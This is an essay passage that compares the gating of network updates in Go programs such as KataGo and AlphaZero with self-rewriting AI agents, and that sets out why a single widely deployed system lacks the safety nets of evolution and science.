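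KataGo, a later Go program, had a looser rule that required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). An equally strong network passes 53% of the time, while one that wins only 45% of its games passes about 9% of the time. The rule therefore blocks most large setbacks but often lets small ones through.

AlphaZero had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single, continually updated network whose latest version always played the next self-play games. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This shows that a learning system can reach a superhuman level without a gate. It doesn't show that removing the gate helped, because the two programs also differed in other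 ways.

AlphaZero could probably do without a gate because its proposer was reliable. Each update was a small step in a direction calculated from game results, and if an update made the network misjudge a position, later games could reveal the mistake and training could correct it. A language model that rewrites its own instructions lacks this guidance. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the incumbent. At those rates, adopting every rewrite would usually make the system worse.

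Go and chess also have exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can play millions of games without harming anyone. Few tasks that people give AI agents have all these advantages.

### What a single deployed system may lack

An evolving population contains many variants, so when one fails, others survive. Science has rival laboratories and theories, and Stockfish's developers can return to any earlier version. A self-improving system can have this protection too if its developer saves old versions, but restoring one doesn't bring back a customer's deleted database or make a leaked password secret again.

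Failures in these precedents also tend to stay local. A harmful mutation first affects one organism and its descendants, and a false finding mainly misleads the people who rely on it. But a widely used AI system may run the same version everywhere. If a change causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks and the system handles ten million tasks a day, it will cause about 1,000 failures on the first day. Releasing the change to 1% of users would reduce that to about ten, which may be enough for the developer to notice the problem and withdraw the change. A gradual release helps little if a failure takes months to appear.

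In evolution, organisms live or die in their actual environment, so there is no gap between the test and real use, although the environment may later change. An agent's benchmark is only a proxy for its real work. Testing the agent on real work closes much of that gap, but then its failures harm users.

Evolution also looks successful partly because the surviving lineages are the ones left to study. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, including many that selection had been improving for millions of years. Life continued because other species survived, but people who depend on one AI system would be more like members of a single species.
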